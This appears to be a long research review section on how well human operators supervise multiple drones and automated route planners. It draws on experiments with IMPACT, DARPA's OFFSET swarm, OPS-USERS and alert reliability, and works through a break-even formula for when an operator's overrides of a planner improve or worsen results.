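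In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 U.S. Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight while handling secondary tasks. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Participants performed significantly worse on three measures and had poorer situation awareness with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting the decline, and suggested that planners could use it to decide how many people a system needs.

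Simple fan-out is optimistic because it allows more drones than the threshold does. In the example above, each drone needs 30 seconds in every 150, so five drones keep the operator busy all the time, at 100% utilisation. Four drones reduce utilisation to 80%, and three reduce it to 60%, which is below the threshold. Cummings's formula also gave three whole drones with 15 seconds of waiting, although the agreement depends on the numbers chosen.

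The evidence is too limited to treat 70% as a general rule, however. The experiment tested only three group sizes, so it could not locate an exact threshold, and redirecting missiles is a different job from judging video of a bridge. Measured utilisation also depends on what the researcher counts as a task. An operator studying the map to work out why a drone has turned may be counted as idle because there is no click to record.

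Average utilisation over a whole mission can look safe even when parts of the mission were not. Suppose an operator is busy for all ten minutes of an emergency and for 14 of the other 50 minutes. Average utilisation over the hour is 40%, but during the emergency the operator has no spare time to notice anything else. Staffing based on the average would leave the operator without help in those ten minutes. Very low utilisation is also risky, because people with little to do can lose track of what the automation is doing.

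### Play calling

One way to reduce interaction time is to let the operator give a whole order at once. In play calling, a term borrowed from sport, the operator names a type of task and a place, and software works out the rest. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a U.S. control station built around this idea.

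An operator of IMPACT who wants to look at a building selects "air surveillance" and the building. The software recommends a drone after comparing travel time, fuel and conditions such as weather, and a second program finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. The operator then confirms the play. An operator who has information the software lacks, for example that fog has reduced visibility, can choose a different sensor or vehicle before confirming. The operator can also steer a vehicle by hand.

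The idea predates IMPACT. A NATO research group called HFM-170, which published its final report in 2012, brought together member countries' demonstrations of one operator supervising several unmanned vehicles. Such demonstrations are useful for showing that a control station can work, but less useful for estimating how often its operator misses something.

The Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated IMPACT with simulated vehicles defending a military base. Eight people with military experience, six of them former or current drone pilots, supervised four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats. They trained for a full day, and the next day each completed four one-hour missions, two with IMPACT and two with a more conventional control station. Orders and questions arrived by chat and radio, and some jobs, such as photographing all four sides of a building, recurred on a schedule.

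Operators did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play, and rated it easier to use. Draper and colleagues conclude that IMPACT supports "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". But the operator managed only the vehicles' movements and tasks, while a member of the research team acted as a separate sensor operator, watching the video and reporting what it showed. The evaluation therefore doesn't show that one person can direct twelve vehicles and also interpret their images. Only four of the twelve were aircraft. The evaluation also compared two complete control stations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from play calling.

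Operators could call plays with a mouse, by touch or by voice, and the designers expected this choice to be useful. But of 388 play calls, three were spoken and none used touch. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong even in commands it was designed to recognise. In an earlier flight demonstration with several drones, however, spoken plays significantly shortened reaction times because operators could skip the menus.

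Two of the IMPACT operators who used speech forgot to confirm the play, left it open while they called others, and took more than 14 minutes on average to finish it. When a drone needs the operator's consent before it moves, the operator can easily believe it is on its way to the bridge without having confirmed the order.

### One person and about 100 robots

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied one of the programme's teams in November 2021 at a mock town on the U.S. Army base at Fort Campbell, where small drones and ground robots searched for printed markers that stood for people, hazards and pieces of intelligence.

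The person in charge, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Most of the planning happened before the mission. The commander loaded a prepared plan and released its phases one by one, then gave further orders such as "survey this building". Software usually chose robots near the target that had suitable cameras, and each robot found its own path. If robots blocked each other for too long, the commander could nudge them, stop them or send them home.

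An algorithm estimated workload every five seconds by combining heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise with a model of visual demand. The estimates ranged from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. Workload on this scale is a different measure from utilisation, so the 60 isn't comparable to the 70% discussed earlier.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. These were spread unevenly across the twelve recorded sessions, eight of which had at least one. The comparison below covers some of the sessions, with the two commanders labelled A and B.

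| Session | Robots available | Commander measured | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | A | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14 November | More than 80 physical, plus virtual | A | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 physical | B | 70 of 432 (16.2%) |
| 16 November, remainder | 91 physical, 30 virtual | B | 57 of 1,216 (4.7%) |
| 18 November, 13:30, shared by both commanders | 140 physical, 50 virtual | A | 0 of 1,046 |

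Commander A was overloaded far more often with 26 virtual robots than with more than 80 physical ones three days later. So the number of robots was a poor guide to workload, and the tasks the commander had to do with them seem to have mattered more.

The first 35 minutes on 16 November are an example of a burst. Important visitors were watching, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Commander B would normally have waited for blocked robots to free themselves but began giving orders to clear them early. Later in the visit, the commander issued 14 orders in about a minute. Similar pressure could arise in a real operation, for example if a senior officer wanted results from every drone at once.

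The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the communications network kept failing. The team had restarted the software with just 30 virtual robots, and commander B was trying to give orders that the system did not carry out. A reliable swarm of 100 may well be easier to supervise than an unreliable one of 30.

Both commanders also said that their workload rose when they had to select individual robots. One called this "tedious" and "error prone", and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. The planner normally saved the commander a great deal of this work, but during some sessions it could not be trusted to keep virtual and physical robots apart, so the commander had to pick out the virtual ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

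Adding a second supervisor doesn't simply halve the work. On 18 November the two commanders divided the town between them. Commander A, the only one whose workload was measured, stayed below the threshold throughout and said that sharing the job had lowered the workload. Commander B felt that the workload had gone up, because the two had to warn each other about possible conflicts and work out whose order had caused what near the boundary.

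### How far the OFFSET result reaches

The figure in "one person supervised 100 robots" is the total sent out, not the number moving at the same time. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different robots during the visit. The total later reached 103, at least 12 of them virtual. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the exercise disabled many robots soon after launch.

One person gave the orders, but others changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on commands and, in some cases, told the commander what to do next. The commander did not have to interpret video, because the robots read printed markers that software could easily recognise and the display showed them as icons. Adams and colleagues expect workload to rise if the software makes more recognition errors or if the commander has to watch even a few live video feeds. Reconnaissance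 of a real bridge would probably involve both.

The two commanders also knew the system unusually well. Both had helped develop it, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly trained soldier might do much worse.

The workload figures allow only rough comparisons between sessions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the estimate came from a model of a person supervising a single drone. The noise meter failed during every session, and some sessions had no usable speech recording, including 11 November and the shared session on 18 November. Stress also appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The 3% is therefore evidence that overload came and went, but not a precise rate.

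The commanders usually rated their workload lower than the algorithm estimated it. During the visit on 16 November, commander B reported fairly low workload despite doing a great deal. Self-ratings can also miss the busiest moments. On 17 November, a distraction prevented the only scheduled rating that would have coincided with a peak.

A manageable workload does not guarantee good oversight. Adams and colleagues show that the commanders could keep the missions going, but did not plant wrong routes to see whether anyone would catch them. In an announcement from Oregon State University, Adams called the work a first step towards more data and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

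### What newer studies add

ASSURE's review of about 100 papers, completed before the OFFSET results appeared, found no field studies with aircraft flying realistic missions. Most experiments used simulators, with groups of two to twenty vehicles, and participants generally had no pilot's certificate or other aviation experience. Researchers relied heavily on participants' own ratings of their workload, trust and awareness. Very few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations.

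Newer experiments have fixed some of these problems. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise building inspections by simulated fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the site in front of them. The experiment measured situation awareness by asking the pilots questions about the current situation, so the result did not rest only on how aware they felt.

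The pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones and still keep track of the mission. With larger fleets, their workload rose and they began reacting to problems instead of following each drone. That may be a sensible way to manage 15 drones when the software reliably reports its own problems, but it is a poor way to catch a route that leads to the wrong place without the software detecting an error.

The design process also showed that attending to one drone can easily distract a pilot from the rest. An early version of the display zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it automatically. Pilots could take control faster but said they lost sight of the wider mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. The final version lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand while the others continue, return home or hold their position. Six pilots inspecting simulated buildings are too few to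 set a limit for military reconnaissance, but the range of 5 to 10 is a good reason not to treat OFFSET's 100 as normal.

Language models may reduce the work of keeping up with a mission, but the evidence is thin. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which seven people monitored a simulated disaster-response drone with and without an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant. Each task lasted about five minutes, and the only results are participants' ratings from 1 to 5. The lower ratings could also mean that participants had stopped checking the assistant's advice.

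Software can already coordinate far more aircraft than anyone has shown a person can supervise. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the GURU system described earlier coordinates simulated teams of 200. To find out what a supervisor still notices as the number of drones grows, researchers need measures that don't depend on the supervisor's own opinion. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* uses one such measure, timing how quickly pilots' eyes respond when they are asked during a mission where their drones are.

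## When operators change the planner's routes, does the mission go better?

An operator who has time to check a route can still make it worse by changing it. The best-known evidence that human changes help comes from the OPS-USERS simulator described earlier. In 2012, Cummings and colleagues reported that operators who worked with the planner found up to 50% more targets than an operator who accepted all its proposals. But that figure comes from nine of the 31 participants, using a planner that planned only four waypoints ahead.

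### Nine collaborators and one obedient operator

The 31 participants trained for about half an hour, then each supervised four simulated vehicles in three ten-minute missions. The planner offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. Participants were told to look at each plan when it arrived, and nine consistently did. These "collaborators" changed about 30% of the plans, generally by asking the planner to fit in extra tasks, and could also add search tasks.

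For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This person opened every new plan when prompted and accepted it, usually within half a second, and never added a search task. The vehicles therefore searched much as they would have under the planner alone.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more. The difference was significant at the 30- and 45-second intervals but not at 120 seconds |
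| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets engaged | No significant difference |

People helped most where the planner was weakest, by making up for its short planning horizon and judging when an area was worth a second look. Tracking depends on rapid calculation of positions, speeds and revisit times, which software does better than people. The planner kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, so there was little to improve. Engagement followed fixed rules once the operator had identified a target as hostile, and the software was good at keeping the armed drone in position.

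At the 120-second interval, the obedient operator's vehicles covered almost as much ground as the collaborators' did. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between plans left the vehicles more spare time, which they spent searching. But the collaborators still found more targets at that interval, so they probably chose better places and times to search.

The experiment doesn't show which of the collaborators' actions made the difference. The obedient operator both accepted every plan and added no search tasks. Someone who accepted every plan but kept pointing the drones at unsearched areas might have achieved much of the gain. The collaborators also had time to think, since they were busy for only 44% of the mission on average.

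The larger problem is that Cummings and colleagues left out the other 22 participants, who had ignored the planner's prompts at least some of the time and had performed significantly worse. The result therefore shows what good collaboration can add, but it is weak evidence of what overriding typically does. The nine they kept also played more video games than average and had no military experience, so they may not resemble the people who would do this job.

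In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that some of the other operators ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans, which increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Clare and colleagues report that about 35% of participants said in surveys that the planner frustrated them.

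### Results without the selection

A later experiment gives a better idea of what an ordinary participant adds. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, tested 48 students and researchers at MIT and kept all of them in the analysis. Each supervised two 20-minute missions with a newer version of OPS-USERS. On average, their vehicles covered 63.0% of the area, 12% more than the 56.2% covered with an obedient operator.

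Coverage varied widely around the average, and the best mission covered 85.0% of the area. Of the 96 missions, 80 did better than the obedient operator and 16 did worse, so about one mission in six would have covered more ground if the participant had kept pressing "accept". But Clare compared every mission with the same baseline figure, and a result one or two points above or below it could be chance. Participants also received some orders by chat to search particular parts of the map, so not every search task was their own idea.

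Clare also looked for habits that separated good operators from poor ones, using 60 missions from an earlier experiment with 30 people. The 11 missions with the best coverage averaged 76.6%, and the 26 with the worst averaged 53.2%. Operators in the best missions asked for new plans more often, spent less time on each plan and created more search tasks. They were not significantly busier, but they were less satisfied with the planner's plans. If the 56.2% baseline also applies to these missions, the worst group averaged less coverage than an operator who never questioned the planner's plans.

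These habits may help operators cover ground without helping them find targets. When Clare ranked the same missions by targets found, the best and worst operators did not differ significantly in what they did. Targets found is the more useful measure for a commander who wants to know whether vehicles are crossing a bridge.

Making operators more suspicious of the planner has mixed effects. Before their missions, some of Clare's 48 participants read critical comments from earlier users, while others read praise or nothing. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that frequent gamers who were led to trust the planner less performed 10% better than gamers who were led to trust it more. Across all participants, though, Clare found no significant effect on the area covered. Participants destroyed a friendly target or attacked against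 orders in 14 missions, 11 of which were run by people who had read the critical comments.

### The break-even point

Whether overriding helps depends on how often the planner is right and how well the operator can tell when it is. Suppose there are two routes to the bridge and only one is right. The planner recommends one, and an operator who rejects it takes the other. Let R be the planner's reliability, H the operator's hit rate and C the operator's correct rejection rate.

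An operator who accepts everything gets the right route in a share R of cases. An operator who checks gets it by accepting a correct recommendation, which happens in R × H of cases, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in (1 − R) × C. The difference between checking and accepting everything is:

R × H + (1 − R) × C − R = (1 − R) × C − R × (1 − H)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding therefore helps when:

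(1 − R) × C > R × (1 − H)

The left side is the share of routes the operator rescues, and the right side is the share the operator spoils. Solving for R gives the break-even reliability:

R = C ÷ (C + 1 − H)

An operator with a hit rate of 0.9 and a correct rejection rate of 0.6 breaks even at 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. This operator improves the results of any planner that is right less than 86% of the time and worsens the results of any planner that is right more often. For 1,000 routes, the outcomes are:

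| Planner's reliability | Wrong routes rescued | Right routes spoiled | Right routes if the operator accepts everything | Right routes if the operator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 150 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 750 | 825 |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 950 | 885 |

The operator is equally skilled in both rows, but the operator's changes produce a gain of 75 routes with the worse planner and a loss of 65 with the better one. The operator might not notice the loss, because the 30 rescues would be easier to remember than the 95 good routes turned down.

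The operator in the first section's example caught only 25% of bad routes. For that operator, the break-even reliability is about 71%, well below the planner's 80% reliability.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

A lost drone usually costs far more than a detour. To allow for unequal costs, let k be the cost of accepting a wrong route divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. Overriding then helps when:

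k × (1 − R) × C > R × (1 − H)

With the 95% reliable planner, the operator spoils 95 good routes and fixes 30 bad ones. That is worthwhile if losing a drone is more than 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2, times as bad as a detour. If it is ten times as bad, the planner reliability at which the operator's changes break even rises from 86% to about 98%.

The relative harm of the two errors can also favour leaving the planner alone. If a convoy will cross the bridge in ten minutes, rejecting a good route may lose the only chance to film it, while accepting a poor one may just make the footage less sharp. If rejecting the good route is twice as harmful as accepting the poor one, k is 0.5 and the break-even reliability falls to 75%.

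Real routing involves more than two possible routes, so an operator can recognise a bad route and replace it with another bad one. If only half of the replacements work, C is in effect 0.3 instead of 0.6, and with equal costs the break-even reliability is again 75%. But an operator who rejects a good route may choose another that is nearly as good and lose very little. The hit rate and correct rejection rate will also probably change as a planner improves, because people may check a reliable planner less carefully.

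The OPS-USERS results don't fit directly into the formula because the researchers measured area and targets but did not record whether each plan was right. The formula does explain how the same kind of intervention can be valuable with one planner and harmful with another.

### Changing the goals instead of the plan

An operator who keeps rejecting plans may have different priorities from the planner's goals, and it could be more efficient to change those goals. Clare and colleagues tested this with the adjustable scoring formula described earlier. They divided 30 participants, mostly students and only one with military experience, among three versions of OPS-USERS. The first had a fixed formula, the second let the operator select one goal at a time, and the third allowed any combination of five goals. Each participant supervised two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with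 orders that changed every five minutes.

The three versions produced no significant differences in area searched, targets found, tracking or engagement over the whole mission. Only about ten people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that adjustable goals lead to better routes.

Operators did seem to understand the mission better. Those who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one goal, and their lead over the fixed-formula group was just short of statistical significance. Both groups with adjustable goals were better than the fixed-formula group at updating a target's label when new intelligence arrived. At some points in the mission with changing orders, they also replied to messages faster, which suggests they had spare attention.

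Operators who could combine goals also changed the settings less often, about 12 times per mission compared with 28 for those who had to choose a single goal. The fixed-formula group had no settings to change, so this comparison covers only the two adjustable versions. It is evidence for letting operators combine goals, but it doesn't show that adjustable goals reduce the number of rejected plans.

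When the orders were simply to find new targets, operators using the single-goal version found more of them in the first five minutes. But the only three people who attacked a target when their orders forbade it were using the same version. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design was to blame.

The operators who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence higher than the others did, but their missions went no better. An armed force that chose its planner by asking operators which they preferred could easily mistake their feeling of control for better results.

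Simply reminding operators of their goals may also help. Participants found 11% more targets in the mission with changing orders than in the one with constant orders, whichever version they used. Clare and colleagues suggest that the new orders may have helped just by serving as reminders. But the orders also told participants more precisely where to put their effort, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

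### What better planners change

Operators in these experiments helped partly by making up for the planner's short horizon. Engineers can extend that horizon, as Whitten did with a global search, and an operator who mainly notices distant unsearched areas then has less to add.

With a more reliable planner, operators also have to reject fewer good routes for their overrides to help. If the operator still catches 60% of bad routes, and rejecting a good route does as much harm as accepting a bad one, overriding a 95% reliable planner helps only if the operator rejects no more than about three in every 100 good routes. With a 99% reliable planner, the limit is about six in every 1,000.

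The language-model planner tested by Sautenkov and colleagues in 2026 is already in this range, at least in simulation. Its plans sent a drone over the incident in 250 of 255 missions. If the operator with the 0.9 and 0.6 rates had reviewed every plan, they would have rejected 25 good plans and caught three of the five bad ones. That review is worthwhile only if missing the incident is more than about eight times as bad as rejecting a good plan. For a house fire, it probably is, provided that the operator can replace a rejected plan quickly.

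The operator can do better by reviewing only some routes. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 routes, of which 900 are routine and 100 are affected by a change missing from its data, such as fog over the valley. It gets 891 of the routine routes right but only 59 of the others, so its overall reliability is 95%. If the same operator reviews all 1,000 routes, the number of correct routes falls by 65. If the operator reviews only the 100 affected by fog, it rises by about 19. A planner's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular override is wise. The case for an override is much stronger when the operator has information the planner lacks than when the operator merely dislikes the look of a route.

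To be selective, operators need to know where the planner is weak. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people who worked with an AI teammate in a fast-paced simulated ISR mission. Some read about the AI beforehand, some trained with it and some had no preparation. The most useful information covered how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. Both prepared groups developed good team strategies sooner than the unprepared group. Reading worked fastest, but it also made people so cautious that they missed high scores. The researchers recommend combining reading, structured training and free exploration.

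### Human, machine and combined control

The clearest way to measure the value of overriding is to run the same missions with a person alone, a planner alone and the two together. The test by Ji and colleagues described earlier came close to this design, and operators and planner together did best. Review raised the planner's success rate from 62% to 94%, so the operators must have rescued at least about 84% of the missions that would otherwise have failed, and more if they also spoiled some good plans. However, the planner's 38% failure rate gave them a lot of room to improve on it, and they also had newer weather information.

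*SAPS* (2026) also compared three approaches, but for controlling a robot directly rather than planning routes. Each approach combined a person's remote control with a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

| Setting | Model alone | Person alone | Combined, depending on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 14 people | 8.3% success | 44.0% | 44.0% to 75.0% |
| Real robot, 13 people | 8.3% success | 34.5% | 64.3% to 77.4% |

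In simulation, one of the three methods did no better than the person alone, so it matters how the person and the model share control. The other methods produced large gains, with people in control less than half of the time. But a model that succeeds in one attempt out of twelve is easy to improve on, so the result is weak evidence about how much people would help a planner that is right 95% of the time.

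*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested a program that suggested what the operator of several drones should do next. Operators followed most of the suggestions, and the teams performed better than without the program, with no significant change in workload. The experiment compared operators with and without advice, so it doesn't show whether they were right about the suggestions they rejected.

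Sautenkov and colleagues plan to compare written instructions with manual waypoint planning, which would finally include people in a test of a highly reliable drone planner. To measure the value of overriding the planner, the study would also need a group that can change its waypoints before takeoff, and some missions in which those waypoints are wrong.

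## Why do operators accept bad routes and reject good ones?

An operator's hit rate and correct rejection rate change with the situation, although the break-even calculation treats them as fixed. The same person may catch a bad route on a quiet morning and miss it when three drones need attention. Experiments point to several causes: whether the operator sees the planner's answer before studying the problem, what mistakes the planner has made so far, how busy the operator is, how serious an error would be, and what the operator already thought of such software.

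Trust alone doesn't explain why operators accept bad routes and reject good ones. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the planner will do its job well, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a route without checking it. An operator who distrusts the planner may still accept its detour because there is no time to draw another. One who trusts it may still check a route past an air-defence battery because a mistake would mean losing a drone. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show how often an operator will let a bad route through.

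### Seeing the planner's route first

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted four simulated flights around bad weather. Ten of them drew their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within set limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer showed them a suggested route at the start of each case.

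In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a poor eastern route when a western one was better. Thunderstorms rose as high as 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed flying through a gap between two severe storms, which might well have merged before the aircraft arrived.

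| What the pilots had | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing tool only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drawing tool, and suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Both tools, and an automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could be chance. The last column is more surprising, because the pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored the most alternatives. Several of them worked out the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

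Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. These pilots did check, but they looked much harder for faults in the alternative than in the suggestion. A drone operator could easily do the same by rejecting a route to the bridge because it takes eight minutes longer, then accepting the planner's route without checking how close it passes to a radar.

The first case offers firmer statistical evidence that a finished route changes how people think. The computer's route ran north of a storm but fairly close to it. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose that one, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. Six of those ten gave the storm more room. All these routes were reasonable, but the two ways of working drew pilots' attention to different things. Pilots drawing a route had to choose each leg on a close-up map, which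 showed how near the next leg came to the storm and led several of them to wonder whether the storm might move further than forecast. Pilots with a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

Pilots who planned by hand also chose poor routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot flew around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without prompting from the computer, because he picked one leg at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one.

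A follow-up paper, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, draws on the same 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers and also concludes that the computer's role strongly affects whether a person in the loop works as a safeguard. The practical lesson for reconnaissance is to keep the planner but have operators look at the threats and the target before its route appears.

### False alarms, misses and a busy operator

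Operators also learn from the planner's mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A false alarm occurs when the planner recommends a detour around a radar that isn't there, and a miss occurs when it gives no warning of a real radar. Researchers who study alerts therefore divide reliance into compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance in a narrower sense, which means leaving the matter to the automation when there is no alert.

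In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested how false alarms and misses affected 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group had no alerts, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable. One of the imperfect sets gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm. Pilots in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

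| Alerts | Failures detected when busy | Average response time when busy | Delay before first look at the gauges when busy | Share of viewing time on the gauges in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds | 16 seconds | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds | 4 seconds | 18.6% |

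When the pilots weren't busy, they had time to check the gauges, and all four groups detected every failure, so the flawed alerts did no harm to detection. But when a failure came while a pilot was inspecting a target, the flawed alerts were worse than no alerts. This is good evidence that workload changes how people use automation, because the alerts were equally unreliable in both conditions.

The eye-tracking data show why false alarms and missed failures affect pilots differently. Pilots who had heard false alarms were slow to look when an alert sounded, and then took several more seconds to confirm that the failure was real. Pilots whose alerts had missed failures looked at once when an alert sounded. But they no longer trusted the system to alert them to every failure, so they kept watching the gauges and spent less time on the ground imagery. In quiet periods they found 61% of the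 camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for pilots who had no alerts, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant by the usual standard. On a reconnaissance mission, these pilots would be paying less attention to the imagery the drone was sent to collect.

False alarms appear to affect operators' use of an aid more broadly than misses do. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Over 80 trials, one unreliable aid gave 32 false alarms and another missed 32 failures. Misses mainly reduced reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent), while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when it sounds). Students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with a perfect aid even while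 the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. They were also worse than students whose aid missed failures at telling real failures from normal readings. Two earlier drone simulations, reported in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), had pointed the same way, but the pilots in them experienced far fewer failures and the measures were too insensitive to settle the matter.

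A planner that offers new routes is a kind of alert, like the flashing button in OPS-USERS. If most of its new plans are no better for the commander, operators will probably learn to respond late, even when a new plan avoids a missile battery. If the planner often fails to react to new threats, operators will watch the map instead of the video. The comparison with alerts has limits, because a gauge is either in range or not, while judging a route takes longer and may have no clear answer.

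Alerts that are wrong four times in ten are also much less reliable than the planners armed forces would want to buy. Wickens and colleagues cite an estimate that such aids stop being useful when their reliability falls below about 70% (a different measure from the 70% utilisation threshold for operators). With a very reliable planner, the main danger is that operators will accept bad routes (misuse) rather than reject good ones (disuse). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a 2008 fault-diagnosis experiment described by Chen and colleagues, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

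A more reliable planner can reduce the number of bad routes flown even if its operator becomes less watchful. Suppose the planner improves from 80% to 98% reliability, while the share of bad routes the operator catches falls from 60% to 25%. Out of 1,000 routes, the number of bad ones that get through falls from 80 to 15. The mission is safer, but the human check contributes much less to that safety, and an armed force that still assumes operators catch 60% of bad routes will underestimate its risk.

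### What a mistake costs, and what a check costs

People check advice more when more is at stake. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some decisions carried a higher financial risk than others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but they lost money each time they did.

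On high-risk decisions, participants checked the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. They also reported a higher workload, but Loft and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a problem because participants also caught more errors. The correct rejection rate therefore depends partly on incentives, and a rate measured when nothing was at stake may underestimate the rate on a dangerous mission.

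Putting a price on checking also shows that accepting advice unchecked can be sensible. A check is worth making when:

(1 − R) × D × L > V

R is the planner's reliability, D is the chance that a check exposes a wrong route and leads to a right one, L is the loss from flying a wrong route, and V is the loss from checking. Suppose the planner is right 90% of the time, checking loses one point, and checks always work.

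| Loss from a wrong route | Chance that a check works | Expected saving from a check | Worth one point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100% | 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 points | Yes |
| 5 points | 100% | 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5 points | No |
| 20 points | 25% | 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5 points | No |

The last row covers cases where checks don't always work. If a display rarely reveals a bad route, an operator gains little by studying the display, even when the stakes are high. An operator who skips such checks will accept some wrong routes but may still do better overall across many missions. Accepting those routes counts as misuse but not automation bias, because the operator has checked as much as was worthwhile.

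Outside the laboratory, the effort of checking a route and the harm from accepting a wrong one are both less clear. Checking takes attention away from other drones, and operators may not know which of five routes is the dangerous one. A wrong route often harms someone else, such as the brigade commander who receives footage of an empty bridge. An operator who never hears about that footage has little reason to check more carefully the next time.

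### The attitude an operator starts with

The comments that Clare's participants read before their missions were meant to change their trust directly. The 2015 paper on that experiment, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that the comments shifted both the participants' initial trust and their trust during the mission. But the change in trust did not reliably improve mission performance.

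Clare's simulation model links five things in a loop: how well the system performs, how well the operator thinks it performs, trust, interventions and workload. An operator who trusts the system less intervenes more often, which may help the vehicles search but also takes effort. The operator then notices the result, perhaps after a delay, and adjusts. Reading criticism of the planner could therefore help an operator who trusted it too much and hurt one whose trust was already about right.

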